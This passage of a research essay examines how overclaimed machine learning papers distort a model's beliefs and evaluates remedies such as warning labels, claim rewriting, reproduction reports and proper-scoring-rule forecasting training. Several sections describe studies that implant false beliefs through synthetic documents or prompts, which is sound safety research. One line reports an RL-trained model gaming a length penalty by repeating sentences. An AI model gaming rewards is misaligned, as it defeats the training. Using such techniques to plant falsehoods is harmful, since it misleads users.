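| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. Tests of their internal activity suggest that they couldn't identify the grammar from so little text. After five tokens, they did only about as well as chance, while the model trained without labels did much better. Longer prompts contained enough clues to close most of the gap, and moderately detailed labels then gave a small advantage.

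A question such as "Does method A beat the baseline?" is also short and gives a model few clues about whether to answer like an inventor's abstract or like a re-evaluation. Labels might also discourage a model from learning the signs of an overclaim in the text itself, such as a single run or an untuned baseline, which it would need to judge new, unlabelled papers. Both concerns are extrapolations from artificial grammars to papers. None of these three studies measured whether labels change a model's belief in false claims.

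### Warnings that did not prevent belief

Slocum and colleagues tested this more directly in their experiments on implanting false beliefs. They put a disclaimer at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts, and a more conspicuous one included the words "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan".

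The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. (The team shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs.) Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false. Either they did not use this ability during training, or they used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

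Before implanting the false claims, the team trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique, but this did not make the implanting any less effective either. By analogy, adding general articles about weak baselines to a corpus may not lower a model's confidence in a particular paper that has one.

One intervention did keep the model from believing the claims. The team trained it on conversations instead of documents and instructed it to pretend that the claims were true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction was much less effective in documents. It would also be awkward for papers, because developers want the model to learn the equations and settings reported alongside an inflated number.

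These results suggest that warning labels may not work on overclaimed papers, because disclaimers failed on plausible claims and an inflated gain of 1.2 points is plausible. But the training data didn't show whether the disclaimers were accurate, whereas in the experiments on implicit meta-learning, models could learn from other training data which random tags marked reliable claims. Labels on papers might work better if developers first attached them to many claims whose re-evaluations are also in the corpus, so that the model could learn how reliable labelled claims are.

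### Changing the training update

Another approach, proposed in 2026, leaves the documents unmarked and changes how the model learns from them. It addresses the same failure, which researchers call *negation neglect*. In tests where notices before and after the text marked it as fictional, the trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

At each training step, the software computes a *gradient*, which determines how the model's internal numbers change. A learned module called Goggles edits this gradient so that the model learns the content along with a particular attitude towards it, for example that it is fiction. Researchers train the module once for a given model, attitude and fine-tuning setup, and can then apply it to new documents. Models trained through Goggles on the same documents, without the notices, identified the claims as fictional about 91%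 of the time. They scored at least as high as before on tests of science questions and truthfulness. The effect also persisted after further fine-tuning that promoted the claims, whereas the effects of earlier remedies had not.

The jump from 9% to 91% is large, but a model shouldn't treat a machine learning paper as fiction. It should treat the description of method A as true and the 1.2-point lead as a measurement that favoured A. Goggles would have to apply different attitudes to different sentences of the same paper, which is harder than applying one to a whole document. The results also come from LoRA fine-tuning, so they don't show that the technique would work in pretraining, which is usually when models are trained on these papers.

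### Rewriting a claim

Instead of placing a warning beside the claim, a developer could rewrite the claim itself. Suppose that the abstract of method A's paper contains this sentence:

> Method A substantially improves question answering, beating the baseline by 1.2 points.

A rewritten version, with invented details, might be:

The paper that introduced method A compared the best of ten runs of A, which answered 84.5% of 2,000 benchmark questions correctly, with a single run of the baseline, which answered 83.3%. The authors tried fifty settings for A but only the default for the baseline. Another group later tested each method with fifty settings and ten runs, and found that A led by an average of 0.2 points on the same questions.

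The new version gives the setting, the number of runs, the tuning of the baseline and the later outcome. It also keeps the original scores and attributes them to the paper, so a model could still answer questions about what the authors reported.

The information needed to rewrite a claim is often scattered. The scores are usually in the paper's results, but the number of runs may be in an appendix, the baseline's settings only in the released code, and the outcome of a re-evaluation in another group's paper. Most claims have no re-evaluation, so the rewritten text would have to leave the size of the real gain open. Rewriting can still correct an overly broad conclusion and disclose a weak comparison.

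Rewriting an abstract may work better than putting a warning before it. If a warning precedes the original abstract, training still makes the model more likely to produce "beating the baseline by 1.2 points". The model could learn to produce those words only after a warning, but Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. In the rewritten abstract, "0.2 points" follows "average lead", so learning to predict the text also favours believing the accurate figure.

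Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues provides indirect support. They started with training documents that stated a claim vaguely or inconsistently and showed obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. A language model then revised the documents to improve one feature at a time. Belief in the claim increased substantially when the revisions made the claim more direct or more consistent between documents, and much less when they made the documents more realistic. The content of the sentences evidently mattered more than how trustworthy the documents looked. Nobody appears to have compared rewriting with labelling on real machine learning papers.

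Rewriting only the original paper would do little if the claim has already spread. Suppose A's paper and 20 later ones all contain the figure 1.2. If the developer rewrites only A's paper, one document in 21 gives 0.2 as the gain, and a model that matches frequencies gives that answer a probability of about 5%. If the developer finds and rewrites 15 of the 21, the probability rises to 71%.

### Errors from the rewriting model

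Only a language model could rewrite papers on this scale, and it would add mistakes of its own. It could broaden a paper's conclusions, as some models did in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests of summaries. It could also invent a missing detail, such as saying a result came from a single run when the paper never gave the number of runs.

In a corpus of 1.8 million papers with five claims each, a hypothetical 2% error rate in rewriting would produce 180,000 new false statements. The original overclaims came from many authors with different habits, but if one model rewrites everything, its mistakes may follow a consistent pattern, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that models are bad at rejecting consistent errors. A rewriting model already biased towards method A might also produce reasons to dismiss the re-evaluation.

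Using a different model for the rewriting would reduce this last risk, but could have a drawback. Newman and colleagues (2025) studied which data best reduce false statements in a model's long answers. Fine-tuning on verified facts helped less than fine-tuning on model-written text that the model already believed. Their experiments did not involve correcting false beliefs, but the results are a reason to test whether accurate rewriting makes a model more accurate.

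A program can confirm that every number in the rewritten claim also appears in the paper, its code or the cited re-evaluation. Instructions can require the words "not reported" wherever a detail is missing. Checking whether the later study tested the same claim is harder, so people would have to review a sample of those judgements.

### Where missing results could come from

Labels and rewriting apply only to existing papers, while adding text can bring in experiments that the corpus lacks, including failed reproductions, careful re-evaluations and ideas that didn't work. Adding a small number of these would correct only part of the bias. In the earlier example, where published gains averaged 0.83 points and the true gain was 0.3, adding a random tenth of the missing results would lower the average to 0.70, and adding half would lower it to 0.44.

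Reproduction reports now have a more prominent outlet. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 with the student reports described earlier, is an official track of the 2026 NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that the organisers have tried to make reproductions more rewarding, because reviewers usually look for novelty and a reproduction offers no new method or record score. They explicitly welcome failures to reproduce a result if the report documents what the researchers tried. They also want studies that test a claim in new settings, which could reveal overclaims that an exact repetition would miss.

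Papers in the NeurIPS reproducibility track must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), so they are a more selective but smaller source than the challenge's early reports. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, they must concern work published since 2025, so a study of only older claims would not qualify. The track also does not collect failed attempts at new methods, which make up much of what publication selection leaves out.

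*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conferences review and publish criticism of earlier papers, including papers whose experiments are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. Conferences would link each critique to the paper it criticises, and developers could use those links to find claims that need labelling or rewriting.

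Their examples show why a corpus may contain so little criticism. One researcher found that the inventors of a new optimiser had tuned their baseline badly, but described the problem only on Twitter, thinking the field would not value a paper about it. Another critique appeared in a less prominent journal and has 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two inventors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

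Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal. They also discuss the objections that important critiques already appear at the main conferences and that a special track could attract petty or hostile submissions. Critics also make mistakes. One team reported that a defence against misleading images was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its conclusions. A developer who had already trained a model on the first version of the critique would have replaced one false claim with another. Schaeffer and colleagues would therefore invite the original authors to take part in the review.

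### How much text this would add

There are far fewer reproduction reports than original papers. In one week of May 2026, TMLR (2026) announced at least two papers with its reproducibility certification. If that week was typical, the journal certifies about 100 papers a year. Not all of these are reproduction reports, since a week later TMLR gave the same certification to a survey of robotics research. Schaeffer and colleagues put submissions to the 2025 NeurIPS conference at over 27,000, which would be about 270 for every certified paper. Some submissions are never published, but many original papers appear outside NeurIPS. The estimate also leaves out re-evaluations published as ordinary papers, such as Wen and colleagues'.

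A hundred reports would also be a small amount of text, roughly half a million tokens if they were as long as the average arXiv document in Olmo 3's pool (about 5,400 tokens). Slocum and colleagues typically needed more than that to implant a single false claim, and correcting a popular claim would likewise require displacing an existing belief.

AI agents can produce far more reports. The ICML 2026 challenge yielded 6,816 logbooks, nearly 70 times the estimated number of papers certified each year. But adding them all without an audit would introduce new unreliable claims.

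A developer could also turn each trustworthy re-evaluation into many documents, as Slocum and colleagues did with false claims. They paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents on one claim. By 10,000 documents, which would cost about $20, their models already showed strong belief in the more plausible claims on direct questions. If 100 re-evaluations each corrected five claims, generating 10,000 documents per correction would cost about $10,000 in total and add 2.5 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of the number of arXiv tokens in Olmo 3's pool. Most of the cost would therefore come from running good re-evaluations.

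Training a model on so much text about one claim can make it bring up that claim in answers to loosely related questions, as some of Slocum and colleagues' models did. One model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced the problem, and marking the generated documents with a special prefix reduced it further. If a developer added thousands of documents about method A without these precautions, a research model might learn A's real gain but also suggest A far too often.

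## Training on experimental outcomes after pretraining

Adding corrections to the corpus deals with one claim at a time. After pretraining, a developer could instead train the model to forecast the results of completed experiments. The model states a probability that a method will work, a program scores it against the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes better-scoring forecasts more likely. The scoring rule determines whether training rewards the model for reporting its actual estimate. Which kinds of results it learns to forecast honestly depends on the outcomes the developer chooses.

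### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a claim holds with probability p and the model states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

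The last term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest when q equals p. For a claim with a 70% chance of holding, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 90% scores 0.25 and 100% scores 0.30.

Similar-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome. For an outcome that occurs 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% would get an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so training would push the model towards certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently proposed rewards for confidence are not proper, so they don't necessarily push models towards calibration.

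Even with a proper scoring rule, any single outcome favours an extreme forecast. When a claim holds, a forecast of 99% scores better than one of 70%. The 70% forecast scores better only over many similar claims, some of which fail, so this kind of training needs a lot of outcomes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a confident guess that turns out right earns as much as a justified answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from that score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it can favor a worse answer. An answer with a 50% chance of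 being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer reported with zero confidence would earn zero.

In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions that were missing some of the relevant evidence. Adding the Brier penalty to the ordinary reward hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% without it), but it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the penalty and 0.46 without it.

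The choice among proper rules seems to matter less. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with each of five rules on about 7,000 questions about news events. All five improved its Brier score, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score and the logarithmic reward gave the best calibration, but the main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences could be luck.

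Training with a proper scoring rule calibrates a model only to its labels, so a model trained on labels taken from papers' own claims would still learn to overestimate how often such claims are true.

### EDB-Bio, a worked case from biology

The closest example of this training on scientific claims comes from biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark with 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The hypotheses concern how drugs change the activity of genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

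Each hypothesis has a real measured outcome, which the model doesn't see. One hypothesis states that the drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of stomach cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 other results, such as the effect of the same drug on the same gene in lung cancer cells. Some of these results are deliberately irrelevant. The model then gives a probability that the hidden outcome supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

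The team trained three versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model. Two stated a probability in words and received a Brier reward, and one of these reasoned first. The third, a classifier, produced the probability as a single number and trained on a logarithmic penalty. The table also shows each model's score after *rescaling*. To rescale, the team used known outcomes to fit a simple correction to the stated probabilities, then applied it to other hypotheses. AUC again measures how well each model ranks the hypotheses.

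| Model | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Trained, states a probability directly | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Trained, reasons first | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Trained classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ranked hypotheses well, but their Brier scores were no better than the constant forecast's. Their probabilities were mostly too low, perhaps partly because they reflected a realistic success rate. In the drug data, about 9% of all measurements show a significant effect, but the team had selected hypotheses to raise the share to half. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

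Rescaling closed most of the gap between Opus 5 and the trained classifier, reducing Opus 5's deficit from 0.100 to 0.029. A developer with some known outcomes from the right field could therefore get much of the benefit without retraining the model. But rescaling leaves the ranking of hypotheses essentially unchanged, and the classifier was still clearly better at ranking them.

To see whether the skill carries over to new fields, Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two of the domains and tested them on the third. The classifiers kept 58 to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in resolution, which is how well forecasts separate true claims from false ones. In two of the three unseen domains, they did worse than the constant forecast.

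The team acknowledges that even the transfer of calibration may be partly an artefact of every domain having the same 50% success rate. Areas of machine learning probably differ in the share of their claims that hold up. A model trained in an area where 70% of claims hold up could be badly overconfident in one where only 30% do.

Some of the test's hidden outcomes also leaked into the training data as evidence for other hypotheses, which affected 53% of the genetic-variant tests. Removing these cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the leak doesn't explain the results.

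### Overreaction to single results

EDB-Bio reveals results one at a time, so the team could check whether each one changed a model's forecast by the right amount. They compared the changes in log-odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. In this comparison, a slope of 1 means the changes are the right size, and a lower slope means the model overreacts.

Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13 before training, so when a result led it to multiply the odds by 10, it should have multiplied them by only about 1.35. Training with the Brier reward raised the slope to 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. The classifier had the best overall scores but a slope of only 0.41, so a model can forecast well from a whole body of evidence and still overreact to each piece. Random variation in the models' stated probabilities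 makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is, except for the classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

A research model that did this would abandon a good method after one failed run or adopt a bad one after one lucky run. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with machine learning experiments.

### Training on leaderboard results

The leaderboard comparisons that Mule and colleagues published in May 2026, described earlier, are closer to the claims in machine learning papers. They built these comparisons mainly for training, starting from 1,918 leaderboards in language technology, and had a language model describe each method without its results. When they checked the test set by hand, they found that about 8% of the descriptions were wrong and 4% were incomplete. They corrected or removed these, but don't report a similar check of the training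 set.

The simplest method worked best. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,619 pairs to name the winner of each without reasoning raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. The fine-tuned model got about 71% of the closest pairs right and 85% of the others.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, with three points for naming the winner and minus three for naming the loser. In one version the model stopped reasoning, and when the team added a penalty for short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before choosing. Starting the training with 170 explanations taken from papers produced coherent reasoning and 71.35% accuracy. But the model never states a probability, so the reward is not a proper scoring rule, and a correct answer earns the same points whether the model is nearly certain or has only a slight preference. Damani and colleagues' reward could replace it without any new data.

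Unlike the classifiers in EDB-Bio, these models learned something about ranking that was useful elsewhere, but the skill carried over unevenly. On pairs from outside language technology, the fine-tuned model's 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared, and the best reasoning version led by only three points (49.1% to 46.0%). On the separate benchmark from 2025, a reasoning version scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for an untuned GPT-4.1 that could look up papers.

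Leaderboard scores are in some respects more reliable labels than the results in papers' own tables. A leaderboard compares many teams' methods on one benchmark, so the labels don't automatically favour a new method over the baseline chosen for its paper. The score gaps in the training pairs were also fairly large, so moderate exaggeration is less likely to change which method ranks higher.

The leaderboard scores still come from papers, so they can reflect lucky seeds and selective reporting. Some papers reported scores for methods introduced elsewhere, and the team had to download 908 more papers to find the original descriptions. A score from another group avoids the inventors' bias, but that group may be a rival that tuned the method badly. Leaderboards are therefore reasonable evidence of which of two very different methods scores higher, but poor evidence of how much either improves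 on a well-tuned baseline. If the organisers ran every submission themselves on hidden data, they would prevent much of the selective reporting but not unequal tuning.

### Labels from experiments run for the purpose

AI agents can produce experimental outcomes that don't come from papers. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 machine learning tasks. The data included the programs that crashed, and the model learned to predict each program's output, including error messages and the final score.

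The trained model predicted the scores of new programs for the same tasks to within 5% of the real score 78% of the time, compared with 19% for a much larger model without this training. Much of the difference comes from familiarity with the tasks, since copying the score of the most similar earlier program was right 56% of the time. The experiment did not include unfamiliar tasks.

As in the earlier tests with new experiments, most of these labels are about small programs rather than famous methods. Careful re-evaluations cover the right claims, but there are far fewer of them than the 32,000 hypotheses that EDB-Bio used for each domain. A developer would probably do better to train on agents' experiments and save the re-evaluations for testing. AI reproductions provide more verdicts, but a failed reproduction is too weak a sign that a claim is false to use as a label without an audit.

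### Correcting a model while it works

A developer can also give the model better evidence when it makes a decision, without retraining it. For example, before the model recommends method A, the software could search a database of re-evaluations and put the relevant ones in the prompt. The closest evidence that this would help is the earlier experiment in which records of previous runs improved Opus 5's rankings. However, those records came from the same setting as the forecasts, and published re-evaluations rarely match the setting of a decision that closely.

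The database could contain general lessons as well as individual results. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) describes a system that scores written statements against the outcomes of training runs and keeps the statements in a knowledge base outside the model. A developer could correct a statement without retraining the model.

Records of experimental outcomes should include how much results vary between runs. To estimate how much forecasting error is unavoidable, *TasteVal* (2026) repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. Because of chance variation, even a perfect forecaster would have had an average error of at least about 0.21 on its scaled measure. A record of one failed run, without any measure of variation, could understate an effect that the original paper overstated.

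Retrieval helps only if the model accepts text that contradicts its training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested this with invented facts because they wanted a cheaper way to give models false beliefs for safety tests. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

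In one test, the untrained Qwen3-8B acted on the supplied fact in 30% of its responses, but in only 8% did it do so without naming the source. Naming the source would be an advantage in a research model, since a researcher wants to know that the figure of 0.2 points comes from a particular re-evaluation. It is more worrying that 70% of the responses didn't follow the prompt at all. Some of these were sensible, because the supplied facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Responses might follow the prompt more often with a well-documented correction or a larger model.

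The team then trained the model on documents, each preceded by a statement of the fact the document assumed. With 10,000 such facts, the model's success rate on simple questions about facts it had not trained on rose from 9% to 86%. The effect was weaker for absurd facts and when a user pushed back. The experiments used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Sutradhar and Roger don't recommend the technique for models in public use.

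Training a research model this way could teach it to treat everything in its prompt as true, including an exaggerated abstract. A developer could reserve a marked field for audited results and train the model to give special weight only to that field. Sutradhar and Roger's method already uses such a field, but they did not test whether the trained model would still be influenced by false claims elsewhere in the prompt.

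### Letting the agent run the experiment

When no trustworthy record exists, an agent can test the method itself. It then has to decide which experiments to run, and an inflated estimate of how well a method works can distort that decision too. The agents in Ko and colleagues' study used the model's predictions to choose programs and actually ran the chosen one only when confidence in the prediction was low. This raised average performance by up to 22.1% with less computing, but an agent that followed only this rule would never test an overclaimed method if it had high confidence in the inflated prediction. Their system partly guarded against this by also running any program that it predicted would beat the best result so far.

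Another way to choose experiments is to calculate how much each one would reduce the model's uncertainty. In EDB-Bio, this extracted about 2.5 times as much information from the first experiment as asking a leading model to choose. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because the trained classifier both guided the choices and measured the information gained. The method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 when judged by the probability assigned to the correct answer. Asking one of the trained models to choose an experiment worked no better than asking the others, so good calibration helped only when the software used it explicitly.

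This calculation also depends on the prior. A yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty when the probability of "yes" is 50%, but only 0.47 bits when it is 90%, so a test of a method to which the model already assigns a high probability of working looks less informative than it is.

### What an inflated prior costs

Suppose a failed run is three times as likely if a method is useless as if it works. Each independent failure then divides the odds that the method works by three. Suppose also that a model that learned from overclaimed papers starts at odds of 9 to 1 that the method works, while a better-calibrated model starts at 1 to 1.

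| Failed runs | Probability after starting at 9 to 1 | Probability after starting at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 4% |

The first model's odds fall below even after three failures and the second's after one, so the inflated prior adds two runs. In general, if one prior has R times the odds of another and each failure divides the odds by k, the difference is about log R / log k runs. If failures are ambiguous and divide the odds by only 1.5, the first model's odds fall below even after six failures and the second's still after one.

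Overreacting to failures would hide some of the effect of an inflated prior. If both models treated each failure as twice as strong on the logarithmic scale, they would divide the odds by nine instead of three. The first model would then be at even odds after one failure, but the second would be down to 10% when the evidence justified 25%, and might give up on a good method. An inflated prior and an overreaction can cancel in one case and still leave the model unreliable in others.

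### Cheap experiments and large training runs

One reply is that two extra runs hardly matter when experiments are cheap. At a hypothetical $5 a run, the two runs caused by the inflated prior cost $10, and an agent that can run a hundred experiments overnight will soon learn whether a claim holds for a small model. In such cases, running the experiment is better than elaborate training to correct the prior.

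The reply is weaker when there are more ideas than runs, because a method initially ranked low may never be tested. How well a model ranks ideas then has a large effect. Under a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's.

A model's prior beliefs become more valuable as runs get longer. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could choose which of several pretraining runs to continue after they had used a fifth of their budget. The runs it chose ended close to the best final loss and used 34 to 43% less training budget than picking the current leaders would have needed. Its forecasts gave no improvement for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model's beliefs can therefore already save a lot of compute when they are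 good, but relying on them would waste compute if they were inflated.

The extreme case is a large training run that a developer can afford only once, because there is no second run to correct a model's wrong estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new optimiser saves 30% of the run's cost if it works at that scale and wastes 20% if it doesn't. Adopting it saves money on average if the probability that it works is above 40%. A model that estimates this probability at 90% will recommend the optimiser, with an expected saving of 25%. If the real probability is 30%, the expected result is a loss of 5%, or $5 million on a $100 million run.

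Developers would normally test the optimiser on smaller models first, which removes much of the danger. But a gain on small models may shrink at full size, as Muon's did in Wen's re-evaluation, so the research model's most important prior for a large run is about how gains change with scale. Tests at several sizes, with the baseline tuned separately at each, would be the most useful for training that prior, but they are also among the most expensive to run.
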